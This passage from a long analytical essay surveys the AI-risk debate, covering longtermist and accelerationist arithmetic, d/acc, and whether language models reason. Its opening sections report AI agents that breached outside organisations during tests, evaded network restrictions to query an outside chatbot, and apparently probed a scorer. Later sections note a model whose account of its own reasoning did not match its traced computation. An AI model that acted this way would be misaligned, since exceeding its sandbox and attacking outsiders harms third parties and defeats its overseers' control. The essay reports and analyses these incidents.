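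Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. Later that month, the Press Trust of India reported that an agent in an OpenAI training run had evaded network restrictions on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run.

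Advocates argue that these incidents bear on two premises. First, the systems' effective goals differed from their developers' intentions, since nobody at either company wanted the agents to attack outsiders. Second, the agents at Hugging Face sought information that would help them score well, which is a modest example of pursuing something because it serves a further goal. Correction worked but came late, as the victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI identified the attacker.

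METR's finding about the scorer also limits what the attack can show. The agents were apparently trying to understand a test, which is very different from wanting to survive, let alone to rule. Thorstad could fairly say that his stronger claim remains unproven.

A critic who accepts every fact above can read the incidents as failures of engineering and security. Both companies were running tests of attack skills. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, and OpenAI's barriers between agents, and between the agents and the internet, failed. Bender and Inie object to sentences in which software acts, and their complaint applies to most of the sentences in this account, because each one draws attention away from the people who built and ran the test. On this reading, the remedies are also ordinary: better isolation, closer monitoring and liability for the company. Before these incidents, Richards,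 Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that AI is more likely to cause mass deaths through flawed, not-so-intelligent systems than through superintelligent ones.

The two readings are compatible accounts of past incidents. An advocate can agree that the barriers failed and add that such failures are how people would lose control. But the readings differ about the future. If better security makes such incidents rare even as agents grow more capable, the critics' reading will have been the useful one.

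One result suggests the opposite, though not decisively. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation with the company's cyber safeguards off. The Next Web reported that the model completed an attack nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. No real barrier had failed, so the difference lies in the models. But the institute counted completed attacks, and a higher count may reflect greater skill as well as greater readiness to attack.

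Richards and colleagues have a more general reason to doubt that people will lose control. AI depends on people for its power stations, chips and cables, so a superintelligence would presumably want to keep people alive. The researchers argue that full automation of that supply chain is a long way off, and that each step towards it gives people a chance to intervene. Their co-author Agüera y Arcas is the Google researcher who defended language models against the octopus argument, which shows that a person can think well of the systems and still reject the extinction scenario. The chances to intervene are real, but they only help if people notice them and agree to stop, and companies in a race have reasons not to.

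### Astronomical waste

Someone could accept all five premises and still give malaria priority over AI risk. Longtermists argue that preventing extinction should take priority over preventing other disasters. The classic statement of their argument began with a different concern, that progress is too slow.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) points out that stars are constantly giving off energy that nobody uses. He supposes that our local supercluster of galaxies has ten trillion stars and that each could support ten billion people. Every second of delay in settling it would then mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives, or about 10²⁹ if computers could run human minds. A utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, should apparently put speeding up technology above everything else.

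Bostrom draws the opposite lesson, and the arithmetic is simple. Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years and each year of it is worth the same. A delay of d years loses d divided by a billion of the total. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains a hundredth of the total. The two are equal when

d / 1,000,000,000 = 0.01, so d = 10,000,000 years.

Bostrom argues that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years", because galaxies last for billions of years. By the same calculation, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion. Anyone who accepts this should care about safety almost to the exclusion of speed. Bostrom coined the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from settling the stars late, but his argument has been so influential that the meaning has changed. Writers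 today usually use the phrase for the loss from never settling them, according to *Astronomical waste*, an effective altruist reference entry.

The sum rests on the moral assumptions that it is a loss if people never come into existence, and that a life in a million years counts as much as one today. AI adds a further difficulty. An asteroid could leave nobody on Earth to settle the stars, but machines that had killed everyone might go on to settle them. Whether the vast future would then be lost depends on whether the machines' existence would be worth anything, which nobody knows.

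### Objections to the sum

Richards and colleagues compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell is infinitely bad, however unlikely it may be. On this reasoning, a large enough stake outweighs every other concern, no matter how small its probability. They suspect that most AI researchers reject the wager in practice, since those researchers are not demanding that governments outlaw the chips AI runs on.

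Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it. The median machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, and the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI at 10% over the next century. These probabilities are too high for the concern to be a Pascal's wager, just as it wouldn't be one to worry about an operation with a 5% death rate.

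The objection has more force against an individual's choices. One researcher or donor might change the chance of extinction by a billionth, and by the same calculation they should still prefer that billionth to saving lives they could count. Collective projects such as elections and vaccination campaigns also depend on tiny individual contributions, but people can usually tell whether those contributions help or harm the goal.

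Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, object to the use of probabilities for extinction risk. They write for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that takes long-term risks seriously but thinks longtermists use mathematics to hide their ignorance, in a way that also suits the companies. Anyone can check how often a coin lands heads, but a survey about extinction only collects opinions. Shulman and Thornley concede part of this, since researchers in an earlier survey gave very different answers when the wording changed slightly. But doubts about the estimates don't show that the risk is small, and a critic who treats it as negligible is also relying on personal judgement.

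Another problem is that distant effects are hard to foresee. Governments can hardly predict what a housing policy will do in thirty years, and nobody would accept a war for the sake of its benefits in a million years. Longtermists reply that extinction is an exception, because it is easy to foresee that there would still be no people in the distant future. That is true, but the effects of policies meant to prevent extinction are harder to foresee. A pause in AI development might lower the risk for good, postpone it, or give the lead to a less careful developer, and if the future could last a billion years, the stakes are higher for mistakes as well as successes. Müller and Spielkamp describe another possible disaster, in which human rights violations weaken democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against any threat. They consider this about as plausible as a disaster from misaligned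 AI. If they are right, longtermists have reasons to work on present injustices too.

Thorstad's objection is the most surprising, because he grants the longtermists' ethics. In *High risk, low reward*, he supposes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20%, that is only four centuries' worth, because humanity probably won't last long.

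If someone cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, where v is the value of one century and v/r includes both this century and the expected future after it. The benefit is therefore f × v, because r cancels out. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. Half a century for billions of people is a great deal, but it isn't astronomical.

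The same logic weakens the case for work on any single danger. Thorstad's *Three mistakes* (2023) reworked an estimate of the benefit of spending $250 billion on biosecurity. One version of the original estimate put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life. If other dangers bring the total risk to 20% a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, because people saved from an engineered plague may soon die from one of those other dangers.

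A longtermist can avoid this conclusion by arguing that the danger is temporary. If humanity faces a 20% risk per century for two centuries and only 0.1% per century after that, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts for 50 centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century. Thorstad finds little reason to expect such a sharp drop in risk. He doubts that humanity will become wise enough, or that growing wealth will make it safe enough. He leaves aside the suggestion that AI itself could end the danger.

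That omission matters a great deal here. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, argues that superintelligence poses a transitional risk. Nuclear war threatens people for as long as the weapons exist, but humanity may have to survive the arrival of superintelligence only once, and a benign system might then control the other dangers. The reply puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why 5%, the answer was "Just my subjective judgement."

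There is little basis for estimating the probability of such a long future, but Bostrom's conclusion holds even if the estimate is far off. If a billion-year future has a 5% chance and every other future counts for nothing, the expected length is 50 million years, and reducing existential risk by one percentage point is still worth a delay of 500,000 years. Real policy disputes concern delays of months or decades. To bring the figure down to that scale, a sceptic must be extremely confident that no such future awaits. Thorstad has shown that the astronomical value depends on one hopeful possibility, but not that this possibility is remote enough to ignore.

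### The case from people now alive

The case for priority can rest on people alive today. An AI that killed everyone would kill all eight billion of them, and many advocates have only these people in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, worries about his own prospects of reaching 65.

Shulman and Thornley make this case with the cost-benefit analysis that governments already use. They start with Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over the next century, then add 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Combined, these come to at least a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people or more. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a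 car accident. In a country of 340 million, lowering the 1% to 0.9% would save 340,000 lives on average. They conclude that governments should do much more to prevent such catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter at all.

These figures are open to all the same doubts as Ord's estimates, and they assume for simplicity that the risk is spread evenly. But the conclusion would hold even if the true risk were a tenth as large, because it would still match the risk from cars, which governments spend a good deal to reduce.

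Shulman and Thornley prefer the cost-benefit argument partly because it supports spending only up to what people's lives are worth to them. The longtermist argument, they say, "overshoots" because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would never agree to that.

An argument that counts only existing people also can't justify delaying for ten million years to improve safety, because those people will die of old age while they wait. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who holds this view must balance safety against speed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) works out that balance and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader objected that living people also want their children to thrive and the world not to end.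 A commenter who appears to be Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the narrow view all things considered, but thought it might form part of a more plausible one.

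## The case for building AI faster

Bostrom weighed safety against speed for people now alive, the question accelerationists care about most. They support speed for separate reasons, including physics, economic history and rivalry with China, so someone can reject the argument from physics and still want AI sooner.

### The will of the universe

The pseudonymous Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) on Twitter in May 2022, as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that several users replied to ask what it was. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

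Beff Jezos and bayeslord set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022). They start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of it. They infer that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. They argue that life spreads because living things do this well, and that intelligence helps life find new resources. Markets steer resources towards the companies and states that use them best, so in their view capitalism is a form of intelligence too. E/acc aims to follow this "will of the universe" and to speed it up.

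Humans have no guaranteed place in this future. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist and expects intelligence to leave biology behind to reach the stars. He does care whether our successors are conscious, and *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* calls some opponents' claim that he doesn't "literally entirely false". But he thinks the problem will resolve itself, because conscious minds will outcompete "zombie" ones that are clever but feel nothing. This is a guess, since nobody knows whether consciousness gives a mind any competitive advantage.

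Even if the physics is right, it gives nobody a reason to help bring these futures about. A reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nitrogen and phosphorus return to the ecosystem. Most patients would reject that reasoning. If these futures are exponentially more likely, they hardly need a Twitter movement. If a few regulators can hold them back, the tendency is weak enough that people have to choose on other grounds. Regulators are also products of the same physics as venture capitalists, so the theory gives no way to tell which of them is defying nature.

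Thermodynamics is also a strange foundation for a movement about speed, because it describes which way a process tends to go, not how fast. For example, paper tends to react with oxygen to form ash and gas, but the books in a library can last for centuries.

The *Notes* also make a better argument that doesn't depend on any of this. Regulators work from simple models of a complicated, changing society, so their interventions go wrong, whereas a market runs many experiments at once and keeps what works. Beff Jezos and bayeslord cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to its variance in fitness, so less variety means slower improvement. This is the old case for markets over central planning, and it is a good one for most products. But selection works because the failures die out and the rest carry on. It offers no protection against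 a single failure that no one survives, which is what long-term-risk advocates have in mind.

### Growth and the price of delay

Andreessen argues in his manifesto that more technology can solve any material problem. As evidence, he cites the invention of the Green Revolution to address starvation, electric light to address darkness, and vaccines to address pandemics. He also writes that deaths that AI could have prevented, had nobody held it back, are "a form of murder".

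Technology's record is impressive. In 1800 about four in ten children died before the age of five, and today about one in 27 does. But Andreessen cites only the successes. Leaded petrol and the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer were also new technologies. Engineers found substitutes for them, as he would predict, but companies gave up the old products largely because governments forced them to.

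His claim about delay is easier to examine, because it can be turned into a sum. About 60 million people die each year out of roughly eight billion, which is 0.75%. Suppose that advanced AI would end those deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. A year's delay then costs 60 million lives. If the delay lowers the risk of extinction by Δ, it also saves 8 billion × Δ lives on average. So it is worth having if

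8,000,000,000 × Δ > 60,000,000, which means Δ > 0.0075,

or 0.75 percentage points. A year that brings the risk down from 10% to 9% passes the test, and a year that brings it down only to 9.5% fails. A ten-year pause would have to lower the risk by about 7.5 points.

The sum includes only people now alive and weights their lives equally. It also assumes that AI would end every kind of death, from heart disease to car crashes, everywhere and on the day it arrived, and that a year's pause would delay that day by a full year. Finally, it assumes AI would have saved everyone who dies during the wait, though some of them would have died in the catastrophe. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, correcting for this last assumption lowers the threshold to 0.6 points.

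Most of these assumptions favour speed, and one of them matters far more than the rest. Suppose AI cures many diseases but can't stop ageing, so that each person gains ten years. Someone who dies during the delay loses those ten years. Someone who dies in an extinction loses them too, plus the 40 or so years that an average person has left anyway. The threshold becomes

0.0075 × 10 / 50 = 0.0015,

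or 0.15 points, a fifth of the original figure. So the case for hurrying on behalf of living people rests mainly on the hope that AI will defeat old age.

The original figure of 0.75 percentage points is 7.5 million times the longtermist threshold of one in a billion. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts about AI and still disagree about a one-year pause that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

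Longtermists can have their own reason to hurry, though. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the one-off danger of launching superintelligence against the dangers people face each year without it, such as nuclear war. If those carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove them, then a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the AI risk by about 0.1 percentage points, even for someone who cares only about the far future. That puts the longtermist's threshold within a factor of eight of the accelerationist's. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should gamble more, and concluded that spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer, since it may tempt such people to launch.

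### Bostrom's operation

Bostrom makes the case for superintelligence from the standpoint of people alive today. He writes that building it is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die during each day of delay.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. Superintelligence would hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

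(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%.

If AI adds only 20 years to each life, the limit falls to 33%.

The 97% figure is startling, and it is easy to make too much of it. It compares launching now with never launching at all, and it treats a year of life in the thirteenth century of someone's existence as equal to next year. Few people would toss a coin to double their remaining years or die on the spot, as Bostrom himself observes. He goes on to models with some aversion to risk, and to the more realistic question of how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. These are some of the best waiting times Bostrom calculates before he adds those refinements:

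| How fast the risk falls | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10% a year | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% a year | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% a year | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Delaying AI for a long time makes sense only if the initial risk is high and safety research moves at a moderate pace. If the research is very slow, people die during the wait for little benefit, and if it is very fast, it is finished soon and a long wait is unnecessary.

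The model behind these numbers greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, but most people die late in life. In a world of eight billion, his rate means 200 million deaths a year, while his own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using a death rate of 0.75% in the same formula raises the best wait from eight months to about eleven years. That is somewhat too long, because today's population would grow older and die faster as it waited. But in this case at least, the advice to launch within a year comes from the constant 2.5% death rate.

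Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have AGI, then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it. He argues that researchers will learn the most about safety once they have the real system to study. He denies that this supports any particular policy. He also notes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

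Readers mostly took the paper as a case for building AI quickly. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) summarised it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, as "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", with a possible pause at the very end. Häggström reads the paper the same way, and calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### What anyone can foresee

Some accelerationists argue that governments should base policy on near-term effects because distant ones are hard to predict. In their view, the near-term effects of better AI are better medicine and higher incomes.

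Accelerationists also argue that technology becomes safer through use. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics improved because people used them widely, some of them failed, and engineers fixed what had gone wrong. Language models have become better at following instructions in much the same way. On this view, a pause would cut off the experience that makes the technology safer.

This is a strong reply to calculations about a billion years. But a catastrophe that kills everyone in 2040 is also a near-term effect. And the end of ageing is harder to forecast than most near-term effects, because it depends on machines that don't exist and treatments nobody has imagined. If accelerationists trust only what can be predicted well, they should discount the cures as heavily as the catastrophe. They would then be left with modest medical progress and a threshold closer to 0.15 points than to 0.75.

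Accelerationists can answer that the cures and the catastrophe both depend on AI becoming extraordinarily good at science and engineering. An AI skilled enough to kill everyone against their will could also make great advances in medicine.

That much is plausible, so the remaining dispute is about control. Learning from failure works when the early failures are small enough to survive. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits both sides' expectations. It killed nobody, so OpenAI could learn from it, but OpenAI was slow to notice it.

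### Incumbents and China

In June 2023, four months before the manifesto, Andreessen published another essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. It borrows an economist's account of Prohibition in America, in which Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it wicked, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it would bring them customers. Andreessen compares sincere safety advocates to the Baptists, and company heads who want rules that keep out competitors to the bootleggers. Bender and Hanna, who disagree with him about almost everything else, also suspect the companies of profiting from talk of doom.

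Regulation can favor incumbents, because paperwork costs a start-up nearly as much as it costs a giant, and the giant can afford more lawyers. How much this matters depends on how legislators write the rules. California's bill SB-1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to adapt from an existing one. Opponents called it a threat to open-source AI. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and dislikes central control, disagreed in *d/acc* (2025), because even Meta's Llama 3 probably fell below the limit. He thought a limit based on training costs was already going out of date, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained an excellent model for about $6 million. The argument about incumbents is a good reason to exempt small companies and revise the limits often, but not to leave the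 largest companies alone.

Andreessen also argues in his June essay that the greatest risk is for China to dominate AI while the West does not. Bostrom makes a related argument that doesn't depend on favouring one country. He argues that if some developers pause, the work may move to less scrupulous ones or into secret programmes, and that if governments exempt national security from the pause, it may move into the military.

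This counts heavily against a pause by one country alone, but less against a joint one. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, the two governments might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors to confirm that the biggest data centres were idle. Buterin thinks that attempts to hold technology back can't work forever, because whoever cheats gets ahead, but he grants that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far. A country also gains little from being first if it can't control what it has built.

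The rivalry argument also fits badly with the argument about saving lives. A country can gain a lead by slowing its rival, for example by refusing to sell it chips. But if every year of delay leads to 60 million deaths, slowing Chinese research also leads to deaths, because a cure from a Chinese laboratory would save people everywhere.

### Accelerating defence

Buterin shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology but thinks its direction matters. He proposed an alternative, d/acc, in late 2023 in reply to Andreessen's manifesto and the growth of e/acc, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27*. The d stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive. He argues that people should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, without giving more power to a central authority.

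Buterin illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Laboratories can already detect outbreaks early in waste water. Pocket air testers get a software update that lets them recognise the new virus, and within weeks anyone with ordinary hospital equipment can make a vaccine from public instructions. Filters in buildings have already slowed the spread. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak without a lockdown.

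He argues against e/acc that spreading power widely doesn't help if attack remains easier than defence, because the result is either a catastrophe or a strongman who offers protection from one. He also thinks e/acc has no good answer to the risk that AI disempowers humans as a whole. He replies to people who would centralise control for the sake of safety that the danger often comes from the centre. He expects that militaries would be the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and that governments would exempt them from any safety law.

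Safety researchers raised the objection that troubled him most. They said that air filters and better vaccines take decades, while superintelligence might arrive in six years. In his 2025 essay he therefore asked what he would support if they were right. He began with legal liability, preferably for the people who use an AI system, and extended it to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over to do catastrophic harm. That would give everyone a reason to secure their computers, but it would also make victims of hacking liable for part of the damage.

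If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. One design would put a chip in industrial AI hardware that stops it from running unless three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military, approve it every week. They could approve all the machines or none, so they couldn't make individual exemptions. Buterin calls himself a techno-optimist, but this proposal is far from e/acc, and his dispute with Bostrom's critics is then largely about when to slow the whole industry down.

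D/acc depends on being able to tell defence from attack, which is difficult with AI. A program that finds flaws in software, for example, helps whoever runs it first. Some accelerationists also doubt that anyone can have the medical cures while holding back general-purpose AI, because medical progress depends on the wider economy. More money for medical research in 1925 wouldn't have produced MRI scanners, since nobody could yet make liquid helium on the necessary scale. They argue that building all the industries behind a cure for ageing will take AI agents that can do most kinds of work, which are the same agents that safety researchers fear. If they are right, Buterin can't avoid the trade-off between benefit and danger, though he can still make it less severe.

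### One list of opponents

Accelerationists rarely distinguish between the people who disagree with them. Andreessen lists "sustainability" and "trust and safety" as demoralising slogans alongside existential risk and tech ethics. Introducing an interview with Verdon, the investor Joe Lonsdale describes e/acc as a counterforce to "the degrowth and doomer movements" and accuses both of sowing distrust of technology. Online, the usual insults are "doomer" and "decel", short for decelerationist.

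Grouping these opponents together has a certain logic. If slower progress kills people, it hardly matters whether someone slowed it out of fear of extinction or concern about bias. Both kinds of opponent also want outsiders to have some say over what companies build. Bender similarly groups her own opponents when she treats people who predict doom and people who predict abundance as telling the same story.

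But the single list lets accelerationists skip an argument they need. The harm caused by delay is a serious objection to halting AI development for a year. It is a poor objection to making a company pay its data workers properly or check whether its face-matching software misidentifies black people, because neither would noticeably delay a cure for cancer. Accelerationists who disagree need to estimate the delay, which their slogans don't do.

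### After the slogan

E/acc was most fashionable in 2023, when Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their public profiles. Verdon founded a hardware company, Extropic. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, some technology executives described the result as a victory for the movement.

By 2026, people who follow these circles online were describing e/acc as more or less dead. This is an impression from social media and podcasts, and the name is still sometimes used. This year a16z crypto billed its debate *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* as "E/acc vs D/acc". But a16z crypto is part of Andreessen's own firm, so the debate is weak evidence of wider interest.

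One explanation for the decline is that believing AI would change everything set people apart in 2022 but was common a few years later. The mood also soured as students who had enjoyed ChatGPT began to worry about finding work. Another explanation is that the accelerationists got much of what they wanted without needing their argument from thermodynamics. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, and his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris the next month that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Andreessen's firm has since funded a political committee that opposes strict AI rules.

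## Does the way language models work limit what they can do?

Many critics doubt that systems like today's can keep becoming much more capable. They argue that a language model only predicts the next word, so it can't understand, reason or plan. Tyler Austin Harper made this case in The Atlantic in June 2025, writing that the models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all".

### From "it predicts the next word" to "it can't"

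The fact that developers train language models to predict words does not by itself show that the models cannot reason. Critics who draw that conclusion also have to show that nothing a model learns from predicting words could amount to reasoning.

Suppose a model has to predict what follows "4,817 + 2,596 =". There are 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers, and most of them probably appear nowhere on the web, so memorising would help with only a few. A model that had learned to add would predict the rest better. Training favours whatever reduces the error, which is sometimes a real skill but may also be, as Marcus expects, a shortcut that works on most of the training text and fails elsewhere. Nobody can tell from the training objective alone which one a given model has learned.

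Producing one word at a time is not much of a limit either. The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second word given the first, and so on:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Any way of producing text, including a brilliant chemist's, corresponds to some set of next-word probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) remarks that the "autocomplete" view is no more significant than the fact that people also speak one word at a time. The paper acknowledges that this ignores computation, which matters because a standard model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token and so can't do a long calculation in a single step. Developers partly get round this by training models to write out their working first, which spreads the calculation over many tokens.

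Kelsey Piper answered Harper in a 2026 essay for The Argument. She installed GPT-2, an old model that went through only the first stage of training, and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence with invented history about a president who resigned under fire. When she added a request for iambic pentameter, it produced a story about a Mrs Taylor and some old letters. Today's chatbots, which have also gone through instruction tuning, answer the question, in verse if the user asks for it.

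The demonstration is vivid, but GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, as Piper admits, so further training is not the only difference. A reader commented on the essay that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage, and that later training only shifts the probabilities. The reader is right that the model still outputs next-token probabilities, but after reinforcement learning they no longer forecast existing text, and a high-scoring answer may be one that nobody has written. The reader also argued that almost all of a model's information comes from the first stage of training. If so, predicting words teaches a model a great deal, while the critics' argument depends on it teaching little.

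Piper also makes a weaker argument, pointing out that a chatbot can produce very unlikely text on request. But unlikely text is what one should predict after such a request.

The octopus argument gives critics a more principled reason to think that text can't teach a model enough. The blogger Gyges replies in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that Bender and Koller's concession about grounding now applies to the leading models. Their paper allowed that unit tests, which check what a program does, would give a learner "partial grounding" in Java, and developers now reward models for passing such tests. However, unit tests couldn't teach a model about physical things like the coconuts in the octopus argument.

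Gyges also cites an early version of GPT-4, supposedly trained on text alone. Researchers asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested setting the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid, with the laptop on top of them. This is close to the kind of practical advice the octopus supposedly couldn't give. It is only one example, and outsiders can't check whether the training text included a similar puzzle. Gyges calls the theory "falsified in every possible way", which goes too far and contradicts Gyges's own complaint that no observation could falsify it.

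### Inside the models

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity to find out what it has learned. The classic experiment used Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small language model that learned to predict the next move from lists of moves, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a second, simpler network, called a probe, that could work out the position on the board from the first model's internal activity.

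A probe may pick up information that the model never uses, so altering the model's internal activity and observing the effect is a stronger test. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that simple additions and subtractions on the internal board accurately controlled the model's behaviour. The internal board recorded each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, rather than black, white or empty. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

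These results are hard to reconcile with *In defense of stochastic parrots*, a February 2026 essay that describes a model in training as making notes in a "statistical word ledger". Othello has far too many possible games for a ledger of past sequences to cover. But Othello is an unusually easy case. It has 64 squares and a few exact rules, and the list of moves fully determines the position, whereas text about a war or a marriage leaves out most of what happened.

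In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) later studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, processes ordinary language. A single artificial neuron typically has several unrelated functions, so they built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. They traced how these features affected one another, then tested their findings by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

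Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A trace of the model's computation showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain the changed answer, although the researchers also found evidence of a shortcut working alongside the two-step route.

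The researchers also asked Haiku for a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before Haiku wrote any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Changing those features changed how the line was likely to end, but only if the change was made at that point. A system that writes one word at a time can therefore select a later word in advance, which is at least a simple kind of planning. The researchers found this planning in about half the poems they examined.

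Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. They were also studying their own employer's product. Their work shows that these mechanisms exist but not how common they are. It also gives reason to distrust what models report about themselves. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had added two numbers, its explanation didn't match the process they had traced.

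In one sense, this is evidence of understanding. Haiku has an internal representation of Texas that combines with other ideas to give new answers. Some of its features also work across several languages, so they aren't tied to particular words. But understanding in Bender and Koller's sense also requires a link between words and the world. Tracing activity inside a model can't establish that link, because one end of it lies outside the model. People who still disagree may accept the same facts and differ only on how to define understanding.

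The first sense matters more for judging what models can do. Bender has asked for a theory of how these systems arrive at right answers before anyone credits them with reasoning. Researchers now have a partial theory for the question about Dallas, but nothing comparable for most of what models do.

### Do errors accumulate?

A model that can reason could still be too unreliable for long tasks. LeCun's formula gives the chance of completing n steps without a mistake as (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the error rate per step. At a 1% error rate, that chance is 37% over 100 steps and 0.004% over 1,000.

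Halving the error rate e roughly doubles the length of work a model can manage, so the formula alone doesn't set a limit on language models. To derive one, LeCun would need to show that better training can't push e below some minimum. The formula also assumes that every error is fatal. Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of them. The effective error rate is then 0.1%, which gives the model a 90% chance of finishing 100 steps without an uncorrected error, and a 37% chance of finishing 1,000. The chance of success still falls as the work gets longer, but ten times more slowly than it would without correction.

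Researchers can test the formula with the work of METR, which gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR's fitted curve puts the model's chance of success at 50%. The 80% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%. Both lengths are measured by the time a skilled person would need, not the time the agent spends working.

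Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asked what would follow if an agent had the same chance of failing during every minute of a task. This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work then has a one-in-four chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. S is 0.8 when t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's measurements, as reported by Ord, by the forum user tdko and by METR (2026) in a March analysis, give smaller ratios:

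| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
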